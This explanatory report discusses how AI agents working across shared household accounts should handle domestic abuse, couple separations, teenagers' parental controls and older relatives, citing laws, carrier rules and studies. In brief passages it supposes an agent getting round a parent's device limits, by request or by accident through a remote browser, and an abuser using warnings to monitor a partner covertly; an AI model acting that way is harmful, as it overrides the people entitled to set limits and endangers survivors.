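Tabassum and colleagues recommend giving help in stages, starting with low-risk, reversible steps. An agent could first list the devices signed in to Ana's account, then help her save copies of threats somewhere Ben can't reach, and change the password only when she is ready. Even a reversible step can be unsafe. If Ana turns off location sharing, she can turn it back on in a minute, but Ben may already have seen that it was off.

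Too many warnings can make help harder to use. Prakash and colleagues recorded 71 complaints from survivors that answers were overwhelming, 41 of them about Ruth, which begins every answer with the same long introduction. The researchers suspect that short warnings tied to the question would work better, but they haven't tested this. An agent has an advantage because it can show a one-sentence warning just before making the relevant change. It must also tell the user when it doesn't know what the other person will see, since that can depend on settings on Ben's phone.

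Warnings could also help an abuser. If Ben tried to monitor Ana and the agent told him which methods would alert her, he could choose one that wouldn't. The agent should therefore give these warnings to people protecting their own accounts, not to people trying to get into someone else's.

### Offering specialist help

A trained adviser can ask about weapons, children, money and previous violence, and help someone plan what to do if the abuser notices a change. An agent that has information only from Ana's accounts can't replace that adviser. When she mentions fear or threats, the agent should offer to find a service that deals with technology and abuse.

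Sending everyone to a helpline also has drawbacks. Pickering said that as chatbots began to mention Refuge more often, the charity received many more contacts, many of them unsuitable for its service, and staff had to spend time redirecting them. Other specialised services are scarce, and Prakash and colleagues knew of only three technology abuse clinics in the US. If the agent gave a helpline number to all 135 people flagged in the invented example, it would be giving it to 95 people whose requests were harmless.

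Tabassum and colleagues found that most chatbot answers offered no support resources, and that those which did tended to link to general information rather than a service that could take the person's case. The agent could ask Ana whether she wants help with her phone, legal advice or somewhere safe to stay, then name one suitable service in her area. It shouldn't email the details to the family mailbox or save them in a memory that Ben can read. It should also carry on with any safe, urgent task she requested, because the service may not answer until Monday.

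## What should happen to an agent's access when a couple separates?

A separation changes what an agent may do even if there has been no abuse. While Ana and Ben live together, an agent can usually assume they want the same things, such as paid bills and a lift home for Mia. That can stop being true the evening Ben decides to leave, even though the phone contract, the family group and the agent's instructions haven't changed. A court may not hear about the separation until months later, or at all if the couple doesn't divorce.

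A human agent would have to take the separation into account. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, an agent's actual authority ends once the agent should reasonably conclude from new circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to the agent acting for them. Suppose Ana told an AI agent to copy her travel plans to Ben so that he could cover the school run. If the agent learns that Ben has moved out, it should ask Ana whether to keep sharing them.

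### What keeps running

Unless someone stops them, many things the couple set up together will carry on:

- **Access tokens.** An agent that Ben connected to the family mailbox can still read it. A new password may not end this. On a Google account, it cancels tokens that cover Gmail but not necessarily those for other services.
- **Scheduled tasks.** A Sunday summary of everyone's appointments still goes to both of them.
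- **Forwarding rules.** The mail server copies messages to Ben without anyone signing in, so a new password has no effect.
- **Agent memory.** An agent that learned where Ana keeps the spare key could tell Ben months later.
- **Smart-home routines.** The hall camera still sends Ben a clip whenever the front door opens.
- **Location sharing.** Ana's phone, watch and car may each report where she is, through separate settings.

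Ben receives all this without doing anything, and he may not want it. If he keeps using access that Ana has withdrawn, he may also break laws on unauthorised access.

When Ana and Ben separate, the agent should keep paying bills and running the heating, but stop passing information between them until each confirms what they still want to share. Switching everything off would cause other problems, because the agent may also pay the car insurance and reorder Tomas's prescriptions. If one of them is only planning to leave, the agent should ask that person before changing anything the other would notice.

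The agent also shouldn't advise both of them about the separation. A lawyer who has acted for a couple normally can't later represent one against the other, partly because the lawyer knows both people's secrets. An agent with a shared memory has the same problem. Ana and Ben each need their own agent. Each new agent can start with neutral facts, such as the date of the last boiler service, but not with what the old agent learned about the other person.

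### Separating phone lines

In the US, the strongest right to leave a shared account belongs to abuse survivors on shared phone plans. The *Safe Connections Act of 2022* requires mobile carriers to separate a survivor's line from a plan shared with the abuser. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, wrote the detailed line-separation rules, and carriers have had to comply with them since 15 July 2024 (*Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Compliance Date of July 15, 2024*, FCC, 2024).

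The rules, published in the eCFR (the official online code of US federal regulations), define a survivor as an adult who has suffered domestic violence, stalking, sexual assault, trafficking or a similar crime, or who cares for someone who has. A person can qualify even if nobody has been convicted. If Ben had abused Ana, she could have either her line or his removed from the plan. She could also move Tomas's line with hers by signing a statement that he is in her care and uses that line. If Ana were the abuser, Ben could remove his line from her plan without her approval.

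The survivor has to send evidence, either an official record, such as a police report or protective order, or a signed statement from a professional, such as a doctor, social worker or victim services provider. The carrier may check whether a document looks genuine, but it may not contact whoever wrote it or judge whether the account of the abuse is true. It may reject a request it reasonably believes is fraudulent.

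This makes false claims easier than a court hearing would. But investigating each claim would take the carrier longer and might alert the abuser. If a line is separated wrongly, it still works and its user can dispute the change. If another customer says the request was fraudulent, the carrier has to record the complaint.

The carrier must separate the line by the close of business two business days after it receives a complete request. Meanwhile, it must lock the account as soon as feasible so that nobody else can cancel a line or move a number. It may not charge a fee, run a credit check or refuse because the account is in debt. Old debts stay with the previous account holder, and the survivor pays for the separated line from then on.

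Boost Mobile's *Safe Connections Act Public Notice* says survivors can separate their lines "secretly", while GCI's *Notice to Consumers Regarding the Safe Connections Act & Frequently Asked Questions* promises only that the abuser won't know in advance. GCI's wording is closer to the rules, which let a carrier formally notify an abuser who is the account holder of the separation, but only after telling the survivor when it will do so. The carrier may not notify an abuser who isn't the account holder when it separates the survivor's line. An agent helping with a request should therefore ask the survivor to plan for the date the account holder may be notified.

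Boost Mobile also requires an email address the abuser has no connection with. An agent Ben can open shouldn't create or store that address. The rules let a representative submit the request, but they require the representative's name and relationship to the survivor, so they seem to be written for human representatives. An agent can help Ana fill in the form, but she or a human helper should send it.

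The rules on call records are less settled. Carriers must leave calls and texts to abuse hotlines out of the logs customers see, but only if the hotline is in an FCC database. Larger carriers had until December 2024 to comply, with an extension if the FCC published the database's technical specification after April 2024. The FCC published it on 20 December, according to TLP's *WCB Releases Download Data File Specifications for the Domestic Violence Hotline Database* (2024). An extension as long as the delay would put the deadline in August 2025 at the earliest. An agent shouldn't tell Ana that a call will be hidden unless her carrier confirms it.

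Low-income survivors can also get help with phone costs, but the FCC told Congress in December 2025 that they must request a line separation to qualify. Android Authority's *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones* (2026) reports that the agency was considering stricter identity checks for phone customers. These checks could make it harder for survivors to start again with a new number. A specialist at the National Network to End Domestic Violence objected that supposed warning signs, such as new email accounts and PO boxes, are common safety measures for survivors. An agent's fraud checks could also mistake these measures for signs of fraud.

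An ordinary separation gives Ben none of these rights. If he has simply moved out, his line stays on Ana's plan until she releases it or a court intervenes. Australia's 2025 industry standard is less strict about proof and generally stops phone companies from requiring customers to show evidence of domestic violence.

### Smart homes and cars

California has extended the idea to other technology. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) covers connected devices and their accounts, and has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*. A separate law covers cars, and GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026) reproduces the latest amendments. The three sets of rules require different proof:

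| | Phone line (US) | Connected device (California) | Connected car (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of abuse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proof of possession | No, but the survivor must show they use their line | Yes, exclusive possession or control | Yes, a title or court order |
| Deadline | Two business days | Two business days | Two business days |
| Account holder's approval | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
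| What the other person learns | The account holder may get formal notice | The company may not notify them | The company may not share data from after the cut-off |

The device law may come too late for someone who still shares a home. Ana might have a police report about Ben but no document giving her sole control of the front-door lock until a court orders him out. Even then, the company may explain how to reset the lock to factory settings instead of removing his access itself. A reset could erase the record of who opened the door, so an agent should help her save it first.

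The car law has a different weakness. A court order giving one person exclusive use overrides a title in both names, but without an order, the joint title seems to be enough proof for either owner, so Ben might be able to cut Ana off from the app for a car she drives every day. An agent shouldn't help him do that merely because his name is on the title.

California also planned to require carmakers to let drivers turn off location tracking from inside the car, without alerting the account holder. In June 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' group, argued that the July deadline was technically unworkable and could halt car sales. The head of the Consumer Federation of California told the Davis Vanguard (2026) that a delay would put women at risk. The legislature granted the delay, and the requirement now applies to every connected car only from the 2031 model year.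 Makers of earlier models can avoid it where the change is technologically infeasible. An agent should check that a particular car has the switch before telling Ana to rely on it.

New York has its own law on connected cars, according to IAPP's *New state laws protect abuse survivors from misuse of vehicle connectivity*. None of the rules in the table mentions AI agents, but California's device law covers a person's ability to send commands through an account. Cutting off Ben should therefore include cancelling his agent's tokens, because the agent might still be able to unlock the door if the company removed only his name.

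### Leaving a family group

Ben needs no proof of abuse or separation to leave a family group at Apple or Google. This is what would happen to his things, and to young children's accounts:

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Ben keeps his own and loses those the others shared | The same |
| Storage | He needs his own plan if he uses more than 5 GB | He needs his own plan if he uses more than 15 GB |
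| Photos | He keeps his own library; a Shared Photo Library is separate and continues | He keeps his own library; partner sharing is separate and continues |
| Young children's accounts | A child under 13 has to stay in a family group, so a parent must move them to another | A child with a supervised account can't leave alone |

The agent should copy Ben's files and arrange his storage before he leaves the group. If he leaves before he has bought storage, his mailbox may stop accepting new messages, including ones from a lawyer. Google may also delete his files if he stays over the limit for two years.

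Apple lets someone who has been in a Shared Photo Library for more than a week copy everything in it when they leave. Both companies limit each person to one family group at a time, so separated parents can't each add a young child to their own group.

Apple's Safety Check puts many of the settings in one place on an iPhone for someone who needs to stop sharing quickly. Its Emergency Reset stops sharing with all people and apps at once, then helps the user review the devices signed in to their account and change their password. Manage Sharing & Access, the other option, lets the user go through people and apps one by one. A Quick Exit button closes the screen.

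Safety Check doesn't control accounts with other companies. If Ben's agent reads Ana's Gmail through a token stored on a server, an iPhone reset won't necessarily stop it, so she also has to remove the agent in her Google settings. Because Ben may notice the change, she may want to save screenshots of who has access before making it.

### When tidying up becomes unlawful

Deleting old messages is usually routine, but in US civil cases people generally have to keep relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. The details vary by state. In *Allied Concrete v. Lester* (2013), a Virginia case about a woman's death in a road accident, her widower had deleted photos from Facebook after his lawyer's office told him to clean up his page. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $542,000 and the widower $180,000.

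That wasn't a divorce case, but texts about money or children can matter just as much in a divorce. An agent can't reliably tell which ones a judge will want, so it should stop deleting personal messages and turn off any automatic deletion it controls. It should also keep its own activity log, which may show who asked it to move money or open the door.

Some states also restrict what spouses can do once a divorce begins. California prints its restrictions on the summons. They bind the spouse who files as soon as the court issues the summons, and the other spouse once served. Neither may cancel insurance, change its beneficiaries or dispose of property without the other's written consent or a court order, with exceptions such as buying necessities. New York requires both spouses to keep existing health, life, car and home insurance in force.

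Doing nothing can also break an order. Colorado's version prohibits letting health, home or car insurance lapse for nonpayment. If an agent has been paying the premiums and Ana cancels its access to the bank, she could accidentally leave the family uninsured. Before it loses access, the agent should give her a list of the payments it makes and their next due dates.

These orders don't exist in every state and don't protect unmarried couples. They also don't apply in the weeks after Ben leaves and before a divorce case starts, when he is likely to ask an agent to sort things out.

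### Ben's four requests

Suppose Ben tells the agent that he has moved out. He asks it to download the photos, remove Ana from the door lock, delete old messages and cancel the joint insurance.

The agent can download the photos, because copying them takes nothing from Ana. It should copy his own pictures and the albums they both used, keep the original dates, and leave every photo where it is. It shouldn't copy Ana's private folders just because his login opens them.

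The agent should refuse Ben's request to remove Ana from the lock. He has moved out and she still lives there, so removing her would lock her out of her home. He would need her agreement or a court order. The agent should also stop unlocking the door remotely for him or showing him the hall camera, because he no longer needs either to run his own home.

That doesn't entitle Ana to have the agent delete Ben's door code the same evening. He may still own half the house or be named on the lease, and in many places a spouse needs a court order to lock the other out. If she is afraid of him, the agent should help her contact the police or a specialist service about an emergency order.

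The agent shouldn't delete the old messages, even from Ben's own account, though it can still delete advertising. If he only wants to stop seeing the messages, the agent can archive them. If he is worried that Ana will read them, it can save a full copy that only he can access and suggest that he ask a lawyer before removing anything from the shared mailbox.

If a California divorce case has begun and the orders bind Ben, he needs Ana's written consent or a judge's permission to cancel the joint insurance. Even if no case has begun, the agent should get Ana's agreement first, because she and Mia could lose their health cover or Ana could be driving an uninsured car. The agent can find Ben his own policy and draft a message to Ana proposing a date for the change. If he can't afford the premiums, he needs to tell Ana or ask the court for help, since a missed payment could also end the cover.

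### If the agent can't verify the separation

None of these answers requires the agent to check whether Ben has really moved out. If he is lying, copying the photos does no harm, while locking Ana out, erasing messages and cancelling her insurance are at least as bad as they would be if he were telling the truth. His word is enough reason for the agent to be more careful with Ana's information, but not to take away her access.

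An agent needs proof before it acts on someone's claim to a new power. If Ben uploads a court order giving him sole use of the house, the agent can check the names, the date and whether the order covers the lock. But it can't be sure that the order is genuine or that no later order has replaced it. The agent should help Ben send the order to the lock company or a lawyer, and leave Ana's access unchanged until someone has confirmed the order with the court.

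Some requests can't wait for that. If Ana says Ben is outside and she is frightened, the agent should lock the door, turn off remote unlocking for the night and help her call the police. If Ben's door code still works, the agent should tell her and suggest she use the bolt.

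## Who directs an agent on a teenager's account?

Mia is 15, so her parents have authority over her accounts that they don't have over each other's. They can decide when she uses an AI agent and what it may connect to. People disagree more about whether her parents may also read what she writes to it, and the best-known parental controls mostly don't let them.

### What parents can set and see

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and automatically enrols users it believes are under 18, according to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. Ana can change Mia's settings only after they link their accounts. Either can propose or end the link, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager ends it.

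Google's Family Link and Apple's child accounts mostly control the device. Apple (2026) offers child accounts up to age 18 and announced a setting, planned for its autumn software update, that makes children ask before opening a new website.

| | ChatGPT | Google Family Link | Apple child account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a parent can set | Quiet hours, content filters, memory, health features, the agent's web access | Screen time, apps, websites, Google Play purchases, access to Gemini | Apps, websites, new contacts, time in each type of app |
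| What a parent sees | The settings, but no chats | Which apps the child uses, and for how long | Average use and most used apps |
| What triggers an alert | A serious self-harm concern, possible disordered eating, a ban over violence, or the teenager unlinking | The end of supervision | Someone entering the Screen Time passcode |
| What the teenager knows | Can view the settings but not change them | Google publishes a list of what parents can and can't see | Has to ask for anything that needs approval |

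An OpenAI safety alert includes the type of concern but not the conversation. The company told Engadget that employees review all flagged content before parents are notified, and that it aims to notify them within an hour. Those employees may therefore read some of Mia's messages that her mother can't. OpenAI says it doesn't intend the violence alerts to cover fiction, gaming or general anger.

Google doesn't yet send parents alerts about Gemini chats. In *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) found unreleased text in Google's Android app telling children that Gemini will notify a parent if it detects chats about hurting themselves. Google may never release the feature. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer* that parents can currently only allow or block Gemini, but that Google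 also appears to be working on daily time limits.

It is unclear whether a teenager can leave Family Link without a parent's approval. Google announced in January 2026, after a public backlash, that teenagers would need it, according to Bitdefender's *Google Backtracks on Teen Parental Controls After Public Backlash*. In March Google was telling parents that this applied to everyone under 18. But in May it was still telling teenagers above a certain age that they could end supervision themselves, though this would lock their Android devices for 24 hours. An agent should check Mia's own settings before it tells her which rule applies.

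### Age limits on agents

Google limits its own agent to adults. In early 2026, it required Gemini Agent users to be at least 18 and excluded supervised accounts, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. In late November, Google offered the current version free in six countries, still only to users aged 18 or over, according to its *Meet Tasks in Gemini*.

OpenAI lets teenagers use its agent, ChatGPT Work. A linked parent can stop it from visiting websites in its built-in browser, and can separately stop the code it runs from going online. Both kinds of access are on by default, and blocking the code's internet access doesn't affect search, plugins or apps. OpenAI's alerts about disordered eating don't cover conversations in ChatGPT Work.

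Even if Mia can't have an agent, her mother, Ana, can use one to act on Mia's devices. In December 2026 Google added an assistant to Family Link that changes a child's settings when a parent types a request such as "Lock Alex's phone for dinner", according to *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*. Google's general-purpose agent can use any site where the user is signed in on Chrome, according to *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. If Mia left her email open in Ana's browser, Ana's agent might be able to read messages that Family Link keeps from Ana.

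### What the law says about age

Laws on parental consent mostly govern what a company may do with a child's data. In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13, so it doesn't cover Mia. The EU's GDPR lets children consent for themselves at 16, but countries can lower that age to as low as 13. Mia could consent for herself in France, where the age is 15, but not in Germany, where it is 16. The GDPR rule applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data, and it gives parents no right to read what a child writes.

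Under Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, parents guide a child in line with the child's "evolving capacities", so they should direct less as the child becomes able to decide more. The convention sets no single age at which parental direction ends. Article 16 protects children from arbitrary interference with their privacy. In 2021 the UN committee that oversees the convention advised that parents' monitoring of a child online should be proportionate and take account of the child's evolving capacities. The US has signed the convention but never ratified it.

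Several US states now require a parent's consent at ages where the federal law doesn't. Texas requires app stores to get that consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app. A district court blocked the Texas law, but an appeals court paused that order because it thought Texas was likely to win, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. The Supreme Court then let the law stay in effect while the case continues, as Cobler and Nguyen (2026) report in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*. Neither decision settles whether the law is constitutional.

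Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have similar laws that take effect in 2027, according to Legal 500's *The Reach Of State App Store Accountability Laws Expands In 2027* (2026). California's law, also due in 2027, makes operating systems send apps a user's age group but doesn't require a parent's consent for downloads. Florida instead bars children under 14 from having social media accounts and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. In October 2026 an appeals court lifted the orders blocking Florida's law and a similar one in Georgia, so both states can enforce their laws for now, according to Legal 500's *Eleventh Circuit Developments* (2026).

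In Texas, then, Ana can stop Mia from installing an agent's app. If Ana allows it, her consent doesn't settle whose instructions the agent should follow afterwards.

### Evidence on monitoring

The evidence that teenagers dislike monitoring is stronger than the evidence that it protects them. *Safety vs. Surveillance* (Ghosh, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2018) analysed 736 reviews that children and teenagers had written of parental-control apps on Google Play. Of these reviews, 76% gave the app one star. Reviewers complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents. Angry users are more likely to write reviews, so the figure doesn't show how most monitored teenagers feel.

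The same year, Ghosh and colleagues published a survey of 215 pairs of parents and teenagers. Teenagers whose parents used such apps reported more online risks than the others did. This doesn't show that the apps caused harm, because some parents may have installed them after something went wrong. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (Wen, Liu and Yao, 2025) cites research showing that the apps can reduce children's exposure to inappropriate content when used well, but that excessive monitoring can strain the parent-child relationship.

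Wen and colleagues' own study is the closest to Mia's situation. They worked with 13 pairs in the US, each a parent and a child aged 13 to 15. They first interviewed each person separately for 20 minutes about tools such as ChatGPT. A week later, each pair came back for a two-hour session in which they imagined future agents for their household and worked out what data these would need. Parent and child separately rated how comfortable they were sharing that data, then wrote rules for it together.

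The families imagined a household manager, a tutor and a kind of family therapist, each of which would also help with safety, rather than a separate safety agent. A father pointed out that the others didn't necessarily have the same right to information the therapist had. Parents worried more about privacy than their children did. One 13-year-old said "AI won't judge me", although he also told his mother that an AI "talking buddy" was a stupid idea. The children wanted to be able to discuss a problem with an agent before deciding how to raise it with their parents.

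The researchers proposed a disclosure rule based on these wishes. Parents decide in advance what is serious enough to report, such as self-harm. If the child mentions one of these things, the agent explains that the parents need to know and helps the child prepare to tell them. If the child hasn't told them after an agreed period, the agent tells them and keeps the child informed. If there is immediate danger, the agent tells the parents directly.

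The proposal is sensible, but the researchers didn't test it in a home. The families they studied were mostly middle-class or better off, and were describing agents they had never used. The teenagers did much of the study activities beside a parent, which may have made it harder for them to object to supervision. Children who are afraid of a parent are unlikely to take part in such a study, so it can't show whether the rule would be safe for them.

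### How much should a parent see?

Ana has a good claim to direct the agent because she is responsible for Mia and will have to deal with the consequences if something goes wrong. A 15-year-old can be very good with software and still misjudge a stranger. An agent makes that mistake more dangerous because it could send the stranger money or personal details within seconds of being asked. Parents may also want to switch off features their children enjoy. Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that a chatbot's long-term memory encourages young people to become attached to it.

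Mia has a good claim to privacy too. She needs practice in running her own life, and she may need help with something she can't yet discuss at home. Schenck and AssembleDebug ask whether warning teenagers about alerts will stop them from mentioning mental health problems at all, though they have no data on this. If Mia stopped confiding in the agent, her mother would know no more than before. Mia's messages also contain the secrets of friends who never agreed to let Ana read them.

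Ana can set limits without reading anything, so in ordinary circumstances both claims can be met. When she needs to know more, the agent should give her the least revealing information that deals with the problem. Usage totals reveal less than a warning that names a type of danger, and a warning reveals less than the messages themselves. How much she gets should depend on Mia's age and on how serious the danger is:

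| Child's age | On an ordinary day | If there are signs of serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Parents approve apps and contacts, and may read messages if the child knows | Tell a parent at once |
| 15 | Parents set limits and see usage totals | Tell the child first, then a parent, unless waiting is dangerous |
| 17 | The teenager sets most limits | Help the teenager tell someone, and tell a parent if a life is at risk |

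No study has tested these suggested defaults. Some 15-year-olds need closer supervision than others, but an agent shouldn't judge Mia's maturity from her private chats. Her parents know her better, and the family can review the settings together every year.

### Three requests

Suppose Mia has an essay due in the morning, but her laptop locks at nine, so she asks the agent to get round the limit. The agent shouldn't search for Ana's passcode or change the laptop's clock, because Ana is entitled to set a bedtime. It can send Ana a request for 30 more minutes that mentions the essay. It doesn't need to tell Ana that Mia first asked it to get round the limit, since it refused and reporting her would only teach her not to ask.

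An agent can also bypass a limit by accident. If Ana has blocked a video site on Mia's laptop, an agent whose browser runs on a company's servers may still be able to open the site. The agent should still treat the site as blocked. But if Mia asks how to unlink her ChatGPT account, the agent should tell her, because OpenAI gives her that choice, and mention that Ana will find out. No limit should stop Mia from calling for help.

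Then Ana asks her own agent for a summary of Mia's messages because Mia has been quiet lately. Ana has more authority over Mia's messages than over Ben's, but being quiet is common at 15 and isn't a sign of serious danger. The agent should decline and offer something less intrusive, such as checking whether Mia has been online at three in the morning or helping Ana think about how to start a conversation with her.

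The answer changes if Ana has found out that an adult Mia met online wants to see her alone on Saturday. The agent can then look for that person's messages and leave the rest unread. Ana should tell Mia about the search, unless Mia might run off to meet him. If he has threatened Mia or asked her for sexual pictures, the agent should help Ana preserve the messages and contact the police.

In some places, Ana may be able to open Mia's account without an agent. Where the law requires parental supervision, Google told teenagers in early 2025 that a parent could change their password and open their account. Google would email the teenager and sign them out, so a parent couldn't do it secretly. Mia would get no such warning if an agent read her mail through a session she had left open.

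Finally, Mia asks where she can get a test for a sexually transmitted infection without her parents finding out. The agent should answer and shouldn't tell Ana. Every US state lets minors consent to this kind of care, though some set a minimum age. Federal privacy rules generally give the minor control over the record, but some states let a doctor inform the parents. In England, the 1985 *Gillick* ruling lets a child under 16 consent to treatment if they understand it well enough. The GDPR's introductory text says that counselling and preventive services offered directly to a child shouldn't need a parent's consent.

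The agent shouldn't promise Mia complete secrecy, because Ana could learn about the test from an insurance statement, a shared calendar or the location of Mia's phone. The agent can suggest that Mia ask the clinic about billing before she goes. It should keep the appointment out of any memory the family shares. It should also tell her that a clinic may have to report suspected abuse, and offer her help if someone pressured or hurt her.

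OpenAI's controls fit this answer fairly well. Ana can turn off ChatGPT's Health feature, which deletes any health data Mia has synced, but she can't read that data, and Mia can still ask general health questions. If Mia told the agent she had taken an overdose, keeping her secret would no longer be the priority, and the agent should urge her to call an ambulance and get help from the nearest adult she trusts.

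### When a parent is the danger

If Mia tells an agent that she wants to die because Ben hits her, the agent shouldn't alert Ben, even if the alert contains none of her words. Wen and colleagues' proposed rule has the same weakness, because the parents decide what the agent must report and also receive the report.

Such an agent needs someone else to tell. It could ask Mia which adult she trusts, offer her a children's helpline, and explain how to reach child protection services or the police. OpenAI lets adults, but not under-18s, name a trusted contact to notify if it detects a serious suicide risk. Mia can unlink her account from Ben's, but the agent should first warn her that OpenAI would tell him.

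A teenager angry about a curfew could make a false accusation, but the agent can send the alert to Ana or a helpline instead of Ben without deciding whether he is guilty.

Parents can also use a child's accounts against each other, especially after they separate. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a mother secretly recorded her teenage daughter's phone calls with the girl's father and stepmother. A US appeals court held that a parent can consent to such recording on a child's behalf, but only if the parent reasonably and in good faith believes it is necessary for the child's best interest. The court sent the case back to the lower court because the mother's motive was in dispute. A parent's motive would be at least as hard for an agent to judge, so the agent shouldn't collect Mia's conversations with one parent for the other.

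Everyday disagreements are easier. If Ana and Ben live apart and set different bedtimes, the agent can follow the rule of the home where Mia is staying that night. If they disagree about something with lasting effects, such as deleting her health data or installing a tracking app, the agent should change nothing until both parents agree or a court decides.

OpenAI lets a teenager link to only one parent at a time, so if Ana is the linked parent, her quiet hours also apply at Ben's, and he gets no safety alerts. Ana would have to pass on any alert that arrived while Mia was staying with him. If either parent has an agent lock Mia's phone remotely, Mia should still be able to call the other parent.

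## Who directs an agent on an older relative's accounts?

Ana doesn't have the authority over her father, Tomas, that she has over Mia. He is an adult, and he directs any agent on his accounts unless he or a court gives that power to someone else. In practice, the person directing it is often whoever knows his password.

### How relatives help now

Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers (2022), in *Unofficial Proxies*, surveyed 42 people in Canada who helped an older relative or friend with banking. 28% had formal access to the account, but 59% knew the login. Barber, Soubutts and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 'Unofficial Proxy'*, repeated the survey in the UK and found the same practice.

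Larger surveys suggest that this is common. In *The Prevalence and Predictors of Digital Proxy Behavior in the United States*, Foong, Zakaria and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 657 US adults. About 49% had helped another adult with online financial or medical accounts, and 22% had done so without formal access. Roughly 10% of the whole sample had known the other person's login, and about 7% had used an account when its owner wasn't there. Not all the people they helped were old. The most common reasons for helping were that the owner didn't know the technology, found the task daunting or struggled with a badly designed app. Helpers mentioned physical and mental limitations less often, so sharing a password is poor evidence that the account's owner can't make decisions.

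For Devon Fields Consulting's *Hidden Heroes* (2026), YouGov surveyed 849 UK adults who had helped someone with money in the past year. The sample wasn't nationally representative. Of these helpers, 54% had no formal authority, 26% said the person shared passwords or codes with them, and 17% logged in for the person on their own device. Helpers with a lasting power of attorney, the main formal route in the UK, were especially likely to use the person's passwords. Legal authority doesn't help much with online banking if the bank's app has no way to give an attorney access.

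Password sharing causes trouble even when the helper is honest. In The Fitzhugh's *Password sharing is common for older adults*, Latulipe and her colleague Zach Havens explain that the bank can't tell who is making a payment, which makes fraud harder to spot. The helper can also see accounts unrelated to the task, and if Tomas uses his banking password for his email, Ana can open that too.

Older people may also have arranged their help so that no single relative knows everything. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2025) describes older adults with cognitive decline who made small requests of many friends and neighbours, without telling them who else was helping. One woman's neighbour came over in the morning to help her put on her trousers. An agent that summarised Tomas's calendar, messages and payments for Ana could reveal what he had chosen to keep from her.

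People don't always use a separate login when they are offered one. Gleason, DesRoches and colleagues (2025), in *A Multisite Demonstration of Shared Access to Older Adults’ Patient Portals*, studied 16,005 patients aged 65 or over at three US health organisations. Patients could register a relative or friend, who then got a separate login to the patient's online record, but only 10.3% had done so. A year of brochures, posters and reminders from staff did not increase registrations. Among patients without a registered helper, 0.7% added one in the six months before the campaign and 0.6% in the six months after it. Of the 91 helpers who answered a survey, 48 signed in as the patient, though that proportion is uncertain because the response rate was 15%. One likely cause is the paperwork, which *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved* describes as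 sometimes so onerous that families bypass it.

### What formal authority allows online

With a power of attorney, Tomas names someone to act for him. That person is his attorney, who needn't be a lawyer. Each of the main routes covers only part of his life:

| Route | Who grants it | What Ana could do online | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable power of attorney (US) | Tomas, while he is able to | Manage the accounts it covers, in whatever way the bank lets attorneys in | Usually no large gifts to herself and no reading his email, unless the document says so |
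| Lasting power of attorney for finances (England and Wales) | Tomas, followed by official registration | Much the same, but only with his consent while he can decide for himself | Only modest, customary gifts |
| Guardianship or conservatorship (US) | A court | Whatever the order covers | The court supervises her |
| Representative payee (US) | The Social Security Administration | Manage his Social Security benefits | No power over his other money |
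| Bank delegate access | Tomas and his bank | View accounts or make payments under her own login | Many banks don't offer it |
| Patient-portal proxy | Tomas and his clinic | See results, book visits and write to staff under her own login | No power over his money or treatment |

"Durable" means that the power continues after Tomas can no longer make the decisions it covers. The routes aren't interchangeable. For example, the Social Security Administration doesn't accept a power of attorney as authority to manage someone's benefits.

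In the US, the law on email is stricter than the law on money. Most states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA). It governs when a company such as Google gives a person's files and messages to a fiduciary, someone legally required to act for that person's benefit. If Tomas has made a choice in the company's online tool for naming someone, that choice comes first. Otherwise his power of attorney or will decides, and the company's terms apply only if he has left no instructions. Under Utah's version, reproduced in Utah LexGraph's *Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act*, his instructions also override a contrary clause in the company's terms unless he agreed to that clause separately.

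The act treats the content of messages separately. According to the summary of the Alabama Legislature's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act*, a fiduciary has restricted access to email, texts and social media unless the owner consented in a will, power of attorney or other record. A Tennessee provision, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Access to Electronic Communications*, lets someone holding a power of attorney read messages if the document "expressly grants" authority over their content. Without such a clause, Ana can normally get only a catalogue of whom Tomas wrote to and when. She might learn that he exchanged 40 emails with a stranger in March, but she couldn't read them.

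The uniform text also forbids a fiduciary to use this access to impersonate the account's owner, so an agent working for Ana shouldn't write to Tomas's friends as if it were Tomas. England and Wales have no equivalent act, so an attorney there depends on the power of attorney and on each company's procedures.

### Capacity

None of these documents means that Tomas can't decide things for himself. Capacity is a person's ability to make a particular decision when they need to make it. In England and Wales, a person lacks it if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a choice. US states word their tests differently but generally also consider the particular decision. Tomas might be able to decide whether to pay a plumber but not whether to remortgage his house.

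A diagnosis of dementia doesn't end an older relative's authority over their accounts, and neither does signing a power of attorney. English law presumes that they have mental capacity, requires others to try to help them decide before treating them as unable to, and doesn't accept an unwise choice as proof that they lack capacity. A court can transfer some of their rights to a guardian, and the agent then has to follow the court's order.

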